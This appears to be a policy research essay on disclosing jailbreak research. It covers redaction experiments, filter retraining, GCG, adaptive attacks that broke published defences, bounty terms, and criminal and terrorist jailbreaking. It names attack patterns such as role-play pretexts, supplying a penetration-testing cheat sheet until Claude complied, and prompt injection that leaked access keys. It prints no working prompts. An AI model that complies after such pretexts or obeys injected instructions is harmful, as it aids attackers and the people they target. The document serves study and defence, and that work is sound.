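AI agents have been less successful at reproducing research in general than at reproducing jailbreaks. Heye and colleagues' agent set up only 28% of the security artifacts that people had been able to run. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. The judge counted 266 papers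 (12%) as fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

Jailbreaks are probably easier to rebuild than most other machine-learning research because running them takes little compute. Nobody has to train a large model, and an agent can try a prompt, read the answer and correct its code within minutes. Fang and colleagues also gave their agents a shared library that supplied most of the code each attack needed, and they left out attacks that require access to a model's internals. Withholding code therefore probably protects an attack paper less than it would protect most other machine-learning papers.

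### How to test redaction directly

An experiment could measure how each kind of redaction affects replication by giving different teams different versions of the same paper. For each of several attacks whose authors had shared everything, the researchers would prepare a complete version and several versions with one layer of detail removed. Some versions would have to leave out several layers at once, because code often contains the prompts, and anyone who can read code can work out the algorithm from it.

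| What a team receives | Closest real case |
|---|---|
| Everything | A fully public attack paper |
| Everything except harmful outputs | *ATTCK-R* |
| Algorithm and code, but no successful prompts | *ContextualJailbreak* |
| Algorithm and prompts, but no code | The eight attacks without usable code |
| Algorithm only | A paper that withholds both code and prompts |
| Class of attack and systems affected | Kaminsky's announcement |
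| Nothing | Attackers who never see the paper |

The last group is needed because some teams would find a working attack without any help. If the teams that knew only the class of attack did no better than the teams that knew nothing, naming the class would not have helped them.

Every team would have the same time and computing budget and would attack the same open-weight model, which no developer could change halfway through. If the teams used AI agents, the attacks would have to be newer than the agents' training data, because an agent trained on the original paper might reproduce the missing part. This could have happened in Fang and colleagues' study, since some of their 30 attacks date from 2023.

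The researchers would need to measure separately whether a team rebuilt the original attack and how long it took to get any attack that worked equally well. Other researchers need the original attack to check the paper and test defences, while the time to any working attack is what matters to a criminal. Other teams would use each version to train a filter, and the researchers would then test the filters on new prompts from the original attack. Withholding a layer would be worthwhile if it slowed the attackers a lot and made the filters only slightly worse.

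In Fang and colleagues' five comparisons, the benefit of having the code varied by about 20 points around its average. If the effects of other layers vary as much, such a test would need about 30 attacks to estimate the average effect of removing one layer to within seven points. People would also have to check a sample of the answers by hand, because an unreliable judge could easily hide a difference of that size.

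The teams would produce many working attacks, so the work would suit the kind of controlled facility that Rahman and colleagues want for testing leading models. The organisers would also have to repeat it as agents improve, since later agents may be able to fill in missing steps that stop current ones.

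## Do defences come later when attack details are withheld?

Such an experiment would measure how well people can build a filter from a redacted paper. Earlier work already shows how much a developer can do with a single working example. It is harder to determine whether withholding details delays fixes in practice, because researchers often publish an attack only after someone has fixed the vulnerability.

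### What one example is worth

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a developer can block a jailbreak after seeing it used. Its premise is that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. People had publicly broken one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release.

The researchers ran six known kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a filter that read incoming prompts. The jailbreaks included requests written in cipher and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. For each kind, the researchers gave the defender one or a few successful prompts. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and harmless prompts.

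After retraining on one example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the success rate of new prompts of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions, such as requests in a cipher it hadn't seen, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but the harmless prompts used for training and measurement came from the same public collection, which probably made the filter look a little better than it was. A simpler method that blocks particular patterns of text did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

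Generating more imitations of each example greatly improved the results, so a developer with one real prompt can make most of its own training material. An author who privately sends a developer that prompt has probably given it most of what it would gain from publication. Publication mainly helps the defenders whom the author didn't contact.

A developer that is told only the class of attack has to find the first example alone, and a small company may not have anyone who can. Peng and colleagues assume that examples can also come from attackers. If a developer can recognise harmful answers after its model has sent them, it can collect the prompts that produced them. This works even if the researcher who first found the attack told nobody, but only after someone has used the attack.

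Anthropic's improved filter for Fable 5 was similarly effective in practice, though it interrupted more harmless coding work. Quanta Magazine wrote in December 2025 that companies seemed to patch known jailbreaks as quickly as they appeared. Retrying old prompts can easily give that impression, because a filter may block them but let slightly different ones through.

### GCG as a standard test

Academics use published attacks mainly to test defences. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Andy Zou and colleagues published with its code in 2023, became a standard test. It automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. A string found on one model sometimes works on others.

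GCG is slow, and in its original form makes 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 rounds) to find a string of only 20 tokens. But a researcher can download it and run it against any open-weight model without being good at writing jailbreaks, and readers can roughly compare the resulting success rate with those in other papers. If Zou and colleagues had withheld the algorithm, each team would have had to test its defence on whatever attack it could build or find.

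In a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando argues that later attack papers have been less useful. Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly better scores. Rando wants researchers to ask whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. In Rando's view, another fictional scenario or encoding teaches the field very little, because researchers already know that role-play and encodings can jailbreak models. Rando also sees little value in showing that a small change gets an old attack past a patch, since researchers already know that patches don't remove the underlying weakness.

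Part of Rando's evidence is that researchers still test defences with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. This could mean the successors added little. It could also be habit, because a team that switches to a newer attack can no longer compare its results with older papers.

Some of Rando's colleagues defended incremental work, saying it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Others said that deployed systems are getting harder to break. Rando largely accepts both points, but thinks most of the improvement comes from the many components that companies add around closed models. In Rando's view, these components protect users now but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has solved the scientific problem.

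If Rando is right, authors can withhold the prompts from incremental jailbreak papers without hindering research much. Academics may learn nothing from a new role-play prompt that still works well for a criminal. Developers do want the prompt, but they can get it by email. A paper that reveals a new kind of weakness is different, because academics won't design defences against a weakness they have never heard of. Authors have to decide which kind of paper they have written, and they tend to overrate their own work, which leads them to overrate the benefit of publishing everything.

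### Defences that passed the old tests

GCG's popularity also led to weak testing of new defences. Many researchers ran it unchanged or used a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

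The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four attack methods. Three were automated and repeatedly revised a prompt based on how well the last version had worked. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. In the competition's scenarios, people broke every defence, while the fixed prompts broke none. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the judge.

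Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by making the user's real request more prominent. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a public set of tasks for AI agents, the fixed attacks supplied with them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

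A third defence, RPO, is a more direct test of the value of published examples. Its designers had automatically tuned a protective text against earlier jailbreaks and newly generated ones. Two adaptive attacks got past it 98% and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with these three defences and those that worked on the same models without them.

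They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, and did not try to measure how much work it takes to break each defence. They argued that a defence isn't secure if a day of work on a GPU cluster can break it. A defence they broke might still stop someone who pastes in a prompt from the internet. A developer would reasonably want that protection, but should not describe it as robustness.

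These results weaken the case for publishing prompts as test material. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough once they had tuned them to each defence, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion if the newest jailbreak papers had left out every prompt. But they could use those ideas because earlier researchers had published their algorithms.

The results also make the 93.6% figure from *Rapid Response* look optimistic. Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance, and nobody designed them to get past the retrained filter. A real attacker who was blocked by the new filter would try something else. Peng and colleagues respond that the developer should keep responding too, so the outcome depends on which side is faster.

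Suppose a developer needs *d* days to notice and block each new version of an attack, and the attacker then needs *a* days to find another. The attacker has a working version for a share of the time equal to

*d* / (*a* + *d*).

If the attacker needs six hours, cutting the developer's response from 18 days to one reduces that share only from 99% to 80%. If the attacker needs 30 days, the same change reduces it from 38% to 3%. Fast fixes therefore help most when attackers adapt slowly. Sending the developer an example shortens *d*, and keeping the method from attackers lengthens *a*, so a private report can do both. Publishing the method shortens *a* for anyone who can build on it, and shortens *d* only if the developer lacked information or motivation.

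### Slow fixes after private reports

Some developers seem to lack the motivation to act on private reports. Barton-Cooper withheld a universal jailbreak from the public and began reporting it privately in September 2025. Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply. A year later, some developers had fixed the jailbreak, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable to it.

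Developers who had the prompt weren't missing any details, so if they failed to fix the jailbreak, there was another reason. Others may never have received the prompt, because some companies had no working channel for such reports. We also can't credit every fix to the report, since newer models often resist old jailbreaks simply because their developers have improved the training.

Publishing the prompt might have embarrassed the slower companies into acting, as Schneier would predict, but it would also have given everyone a working attack on those companies' models in the meantime. The case shows that private reporting can fail. We can't tell whether publication would have worked better, because nobody published a similar jailbreak at the same time for comparison.

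The security firm Alt Security provides an apparent comparison of public and private disclosure. In November 2026 it told Newsweek that developers had released fixes for five flaws it had identified publicly, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes them as flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants use other programs. They are ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks, and most came from how developers had implemented the standard.

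A higher fix rate among published flaws could arise even if publication had no effect. Suppose a firm reports 40 flaws to developers on the same day, the developers fix ten each month, and the firm publishes each flaw as soon as it is fixed. After two months, 20 flaws are fixed and published, and the other 20 are neither. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that publication led to the fixes, even though the firm published each flaw only after it was fixed.

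At least one of Alt Security's flaws seems to fit this explanation. Amazon Web Services confirmed the flaw in an October 27 bulletin that advised users to upgrade, so a fixed version already existed. The private flaws may also be newer. The researchers first searched by hand and then used an AI tool, and one of them said the faster search with the tool took three days. If most of the private reports came from those three days, developers had less time to deal with them. Determining whether publication mattered would require knowing when Alt Security reported each flaw, when the developer fixed it and when the public heard of it.

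A finder who publishes only when a deadline passes creates the opposite false impression. Project Zero made 95 flaws public before users could get a patch, in each case because the fix was too slow to meet the deadline. Someone who compared these with the flaws that vendors fixed on time might wrongly conclude that publication delays fixes.

Publicity could still affect which flaws a company fixes first when it has too many reports. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, told Matthews that businesses receive so many warnings that they "can't fix it all". Such a company may fix a published flaw sooner, but if the same engineers do the work, another flaw has to wait longer. A study that covered only the published flaw would count this as a faster fix.

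### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Another problem is knowing whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak at all. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item dated December 5, describes a researcher who found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company went public in November, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not reply to further messages.

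The item links to an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July 2026 summary, gives that article's title and attributes its argument to a researcher named Kuszmar, who wants companies to slow deployment and be more open. The July article could be the source for the seven jailbreaks. But it came out about four months before the November test, so it can't be the original source for the claim that Inception still worked, unless someone has since updated it. For now, the only evidence for the later complaint is a news site's account of what the researcher said.

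Inception was also public knowledge. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak of that name, apparently the same one, in April 2025. The note explained in general terms that it relies on fictional scenarios and listed it as affecting several companies' services. If it is the same jailbreak, developers had about 19 months of public warning, and Anthropic also had a private report, but one of the most safety-conscious companies still hadn't blocked it permanently.

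There are more ordinary explanations than neglect. "Resolved" may describe the report's status rather than the model's behaviour. Or Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on the model it offered at the time, then released another on which they worked again. Software developers guard against this by keeping a test for each old flaw and running it on every new version. An AI developer could do the same with old jailbreaks if it had the exact prompts, which a private report can supply.

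The word "resolved" can also describe a partial fix. Suppose a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before a fix and 3% afterwards. A developer could fairly call the fix a success, but a researcher who tried the jailbreak 50 times would have a 78% chance of seeing it work at least once, and could then truthfully report that it still works. They could settle the dispute only by running the same requests many times before and after the fix, with the same judge.

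### How to compare fix times fairly

None of these cases compares similar jailbreaks that differ only in whether someone published them. A study that did so would need to measure the time from the day a developer first received a working example until the attack's success rate fell below a chosen level, such as a tenth of the original, and stayed there for 30 days. The researchers would have to test the attack themselves every week, because a developer may use "resolved" to mean something else.

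They could begin with records of past attacks. To avoid the mistake in the example of the 40 flaws, they would count each attack as withheld until the day of publication and as published from then on. If λ₀(*t*) is the daily chance that a developer fixes a withheld attack *t* days after the report, the model is

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × *k*^(*P*(*t*)),

where *P*(*t*) is 0 before publication and 1 afterwards. If *k* is 1, publication makes no difference, and if it is 2, publication doubles the daily chance of a fix. For software, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues estimated a value of nearly two and a half. Attacks that nobody has fixed stay in the analysis as fixes that hadn't happened by the last day of testing. Leaving them out would make slow developers look fast.

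Records can't remove every bias because, as with software flaws, finders choose which attacks to publish. A trial could avoid that by choosing publication dates at random. All affected developers would get the full details on the first day, and each attack would go into one of these groups:

| Group | What developers hear about publication | When the public gets the details |
|---|---|---|
| Private | No publication during the trial | After day 180 |
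| Deadline | Publication on day 90 | Day 90 |
| Early | Publication on day 14 | Day 14 |

Just before day 90, any difference between the private and deadline groups would come from the threat of publication alone, because neither set of attacks would have been published. If the deadline group did as well as the early group, authors could benefit from the pressure without exposing users to an unfixed attack for months. The researchers would also track some old attacks that they reported to no one during the trial. If those stopped working too, general improvements in the models would explain part of the apparent effect.

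If developers fixed 50% of the attacks in one group by day 90 and 70% in another, such a trial would need about 93 attacks per group, or about 280 across the three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten per group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 20% against 80%. The attacks would also have to be quite different from one another, because a fix for a published attack could protect against a similar one in the private group and hide the effect of publication. *Rapid Response* showed that a filter trained on one example also blocks many of its variants.

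The organisers would also have to choose attacks that do little damage when published. Developers probably give those a low priority, so a trial might show that publicity speeds up minor fixes, but not whether it speeds up the fix for a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons. For dangerous attacks, it would be more defensible to randomise whether a private report has a deadline, provided the organisers could extend it.

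An easier study could look at academic defences. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 22 had usable code and eight did not. Researchers could record how long it took for a defence paper to test against each attack, then run adaptive attacks on those defences. The second step is needed because easily available code may lead to more tests without better defences, as happened with GCG. The comparison would still be rough, since researchers may have more reason to release their code and keep it working when many people want to test their attack.

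## Do real attackers use published AI attacks?

Keeping a method out of a paper protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have copied it from there. Threat reports from AI developers and security firms show that criminals, spies and terrorists jailbreak models. When the reports describe the method, it is mostly a simple pretext that the attacker could have made up. No evidence so far connects any of these cases to an academic paper. Some attackers may still have used one, since investigators seldom trace where an attacker learned a technique.

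### Simple pretexts and public tools

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), hackers often tell Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert. One group had it play a router specialist and then look for flaws in router software. The makers of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that consults Gemini while it runs, also gave Gemini a harmless persona. This kind of role-play has been widely known for years, so redacting a new paper wouldn't have kept it from these attackers.

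Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude at first refused to help with hacking. The attacker then gave Claude a long cheat sheet on penetration testing (breaking into systems with their owners' permission) as background for the project, and Claude complied in later sessions. The attacker eventually took full control of a server at a civil registry. Such cheat sheets are easy to find, and no policy on jailbreak papers would cover them.

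Many attackers don't need a jailbreak. Google's analysts say hackers mostly use AI models like everyone else, to look things up and solve technical problems. Models also answer some requests they should refuse. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites tests in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, although the answers to the rest weren't necessarily useful.

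Attackers who use AI to attack ordinary software do use other published security work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that several groups ran their operations on PentAGI and similar hacking programs that anyone can download. One extortionist appeared to collect bug-bounty reports to learn about particular targets.

One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report did attack AI systems, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker used prompt injection to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal its access keys, then tried the same approach on about 30 other AI companies in four days, but never got access to the model. Researchers had been writing about prompt injection for years by then, so the attacker could have learned the general idea almost anywhere.

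We can't estimate from these cases how often misuse succeeds, because Anthropic says they are the most notable activity it found and "aren't typical misuse." One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets with Claude's help, but Anthropic might not have reported a less successful activist. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may explain that, but the public also had access to Fable for less than three of the nine months covered.

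### Jailbreaks for sale

Attackers who can't jailbreak a model themselves can buy access to one that someone else has jailbroken. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals. Researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Google says Xanthorox does much the same, though its sellers claim to have their own model.

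A seller with one working jailbreak can use it to serve every customer. Redaction is supposed to work best against people with little skill, but they can get around it by buying from such a seller. The seller might have taken the method from a paper, though, and redacting that paper would then have affected every customer at once.

Some of these services offer very little. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that one "hacker AI", whose source code leaked, was an open-weight Mistral model instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. It mostly summarised public security articles. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Other services are more capable. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Luciferus, which the security firm Sophos says can write malware.

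Van hamme's *Jailbreaking* argues that attackers will prefer open-weight models with the safeguards removed, because the safeguards only have to be removed once, while a jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working at any time. But many attackers seem willing to accept that risk. Cisco's security researchers studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models and easily got past the safeguards. The sample probably exaggerates the preference for closed models, because some of the logs came from Claude Code and Codex, which normally run their developers' own closed models.

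Attackers also jailbreak models from developers that release their weights. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on an agent that used a jailbroken DeepSeek model.

### Russian-speaking criminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals as a reason to improve disclosure. At least two such cases are known. In one, a person calling themselves Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models (Mascellino, 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*). Trim had appeared on a Russian-language crime forum on March 13, 2026, and shared methods that supposedly got past Claude Opus's safeguards, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому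 — соучастник* that other criminals then began testing the method and passing it on.

Those criminals got a published jailbreak from Trim. It is unclear where Trim got it, since posting a method on a forum doesn't show who invented it.

The other case involves a Russian-speaking fraudster who ran a Telegram channel for American supporters of Donald Trump. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that from September 2025 this person used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts, run a chatbot and guess victims' passwords. The origin of this jailbreak is also unknown.

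Criminals may also claim jailbreaks they don't have. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions one day after its release. If the claim was true, the user did it before any paper about that model could have come out, though the idea might have come from an older paper.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because Russian-speaking criminals were using them to try to develop password stealers and other malware. The criminals may not have needed a jailbreak, since a programmer can ask for many parts of such a program without revealing what they are for.

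### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives held training sessions for one of the group's two main factions, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The operatives brought laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak models. When a model refused a request, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch to another account.

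So the fighters learned from other militants, and Juelich thinks the knowledge spreads by the same routes as weapons skills. The interviews don't show how the trainers learned, and both academics and hobbyists had published jailbreaks by 2023. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, another simple pretext that people can think of without reading a paper.

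Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. The study doesn't measure how much AI contributed or claim that the attacks would have been impossible without it. It also relies on people's memories of a secretive programme that most fighters couldn't use directly. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) dates the latest use covered by the study to mid-2025, so the same tricks may fail on current models.

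### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

Security researchers had noticed a gap between academic attacks and real ones before jailbreaks became a large field. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that this gap exists. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would affect a model's output. Many academic attacks, including the jailbreak method GCG, use gradients to find the change that fools the model, and computing them normally requires the model's weights.

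*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarizes work by Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities, who couldn't identify a real attacker who used published AI attacks. They argued that criminals use simple tricks because those are cheap and work well enough. For systems that detect network break-ins, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders usually can't see the model's gradients, and that the systems aren't designed for outsiders to query.

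An attacker who can't compute gradients can still benefit from such a paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that such an attacker could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. If a paper shows that a detector has this kind of weakness, an attacker knows that a cruder search might be worth the time.

AI agents weaken the argument that published attacks take too much effort to rebuild. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt a published jailbreak in about 28 minutes on average. That saves almost no time for an expert who could jailbreak the target model in 30 minutes. But if the model would take the expert five hours, agents could rebuild about ten published attacks in that time. Many of these might fail on a newer model, but the attacker needs only one to work.

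Some hackers already use AI to study published software flaws. Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check sample exploits. Using AI on jailbreak papers in the same way wouldn't take much more skill, but the attacker would need a model that would write the code.

The rest of the argument still holds with agents. If telling a model to play a security expert works, an attacker has no reason to rebuild a published attack, and if one model is too well defended, the attacker can switch to another. Apruzzese and colleagues are probably still right about most attackers, but their 2022 evidence is a poor guide to what attackers will do once the simple tricks stop working.

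### Why threat reports can't give a rate

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and a copied jailbreak may be easier to detect than a new one. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 300 with a public jailbreak and 700 with their own pretexts. The developer has trained its filters on public jailbreaks, so it catches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. Of the 250 people it catches, 180 (72%) used a public jailbreak, compared with 30% of everyone who misused the model.

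The bias can also go the other way. If the developer's analysts write up only new or surprising cases, they may leave out all 180. A developer also never sees what people do with downloaded models on their own computers.

Exposed logs like those Cisco studied aren't limited to attacks the developer detected, but they over-represent careless attackers. Even with a complete log, an analyst may not be able to tell where a prompt came from. Analysts also have little reason to spend days finding out, because they can ban an account and improve a filter without knowing what the account's owner had been reading.

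### How to trace misuse to a publication

Researchers could count attacks on published software flaws partly because each flaw has a catalogue number and security software can recognise many of the exploits. Jailbreaks are harder to count because they have no such numbers and attackers can keep rewording them. A study tracing real attacks back to published methods would need a dated library of those methods that covered forums and social media as well as papers, since a paper may describe something that hobbyists posted months earlier.

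The researchers would then search conversations with several developers' models for matches. They would need random samples of all traffic, because samples of detected misuse would have the bias described above. To protect users' privacy, the developers could run the search themselves and release only the counts. The samples would have to be huge. If one conversation in a million uses a particular method, a sample needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one that uses it.

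A match wouldn't prove copying, because two people can easily invent the same role-play. The researchers could compare how use changed around the publication date with how it changed for similar methods that authors withheld:

effect of publication = (published after − published before) − (withheld after − withheld before).

For example, if use of a published method rose from 2 to 12 conversations per million while use of similar withheld methods rose from 2 to 5, publication would account for about 7 of the extra 10. The estimate is valid only if use of both kinds of method would otherwise have followed the same trend. That may not hold, because authors may withhold the most dangerous methods, which criminals have more reason to look for.

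Authors could make copying easier to spot by adding an odd but harmless detail to each prompt they publish, much as mapmakers have added fake streets to catch people who copy their maps. An attacker who pasted the prompt would paste the detail too. Counting the attacks that contain the detail would give a minimum for how many were copied, since rewording a prompt with an AI model would probably remove it.

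The study would also have to record what the same people tried before and after the published method. Withholding a published prompt would have stopped them if they gave up after it failed, but would have delayed them by only a few minutes if most of them soon succeeded with their own pretext.

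## Who receives the details that are kept from the public?

An author who withholds a method from the public still has to get it to the people who can fix the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous biology answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and also works on Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. No single report reliably reaches all four companies. Each company sets its own reporting terms, and the one that receives a report usually decides how serious the flaw is and when the researcher may discuss it.

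### Bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI runs a public bounty for safety flaws, but jailbreaks don't qualify. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), the company offers rewards for prompt injection that hijacks another user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It directs people who find jailbreaks to private programmes on particular kinds of harm.

Under its April terms, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, moved it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

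OpenAI chooses the participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The April terms put "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under the NDA. Read literally, this stops participants from even saying they found a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe such restrictions as indefinite. They also report complaints on the forum Hacker News that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission.

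OpenAI has since raised its rewards for other flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty can now earn more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. There is no sign that OpenAI also loosened the NDA.

Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks is similar. The company offered researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it hadn't yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Keeping such a jailbreak secret doesn't expose the filters' users, since they have none yet, but the same method may work on models that people already use.

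Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers outside these two bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which invites anyone to email it jailbreaks with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. The invitation appears in both its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and its bug-bounty policy of May 2026, though the two give different addresses.

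A researcher can email Anthropic without signing an NDA, but may not get much legal protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. A jailbreaker therefore can't be sure that this promise applies, or that Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days does.

Anthropic also asks people who find software flaws in its systems to wait for its written confirmation before publishing, but sets itself no deadline for giving it. It does set deadlines when its own staff find flaws in other companies' software. Jailbreaks are often harder to fix, which may justify a longer wait, but a researcher whose report stalls has no deadline to hold Anthropic to.

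The terms for hacking-related jailbreaks are much more open. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic set up a channel for them on HackerOne, which companies use to receive reports of flaws. Anyone can submit a Fable 5 jailbreak there without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers.

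Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously. That is plausible, but safety may also be a reason. If a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's developer can often patch the flaw, but no patch can protect people from instructions for making a weapon. This would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but not forbidding researchers to say that a fixed jailbreak existed.

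| Route | Who can use it | Top reward | When the researcher may publish | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | No date given | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $25,000 (2025) | With Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber channel | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
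| Email to Anthropic | Anyone | None offered | Unclear, because the waiting rule was written for software flaws | Encouraged |

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks. Google offers feedback buttons for those instead, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for illegal content, but warns that it may not act on reports. Neither option lets the user describe the jailbreak method, so the researcher with the biology jailbreak could flag one dangerous answer but not explain how to get others like it.

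Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the current bounty, help explain the exclusion. They cover attacks on other users but exclude what people get a model to produce in their own sessions. OpenAI's public bounty makes much the same distinction. This distinction suits a security team whose job is to protect customers from attackers, but in a jailbreak the customer is the attacker, and the people in danger may never have used the product.

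As of August 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI also excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports partly out of fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Understaffing would also explain the lack of a reply, and one unanswered email isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

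### Why a report may stop at one company

If the researcher with the biology jailbreak goes to OpenAI's bounty first, the NDA may prevent them from warning the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the rules on this "legally ambiguous". The researcher could avoid this by contacting the other companies before signing, but would have to know about the NDA problem in advance.

OpenAI itself could pass on the jailbreak, since the NDA is meant to restrict the researcher. But in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. They surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, so missing procedures don't fully explain the lack of sharing.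 Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages companies from using these arrangements.

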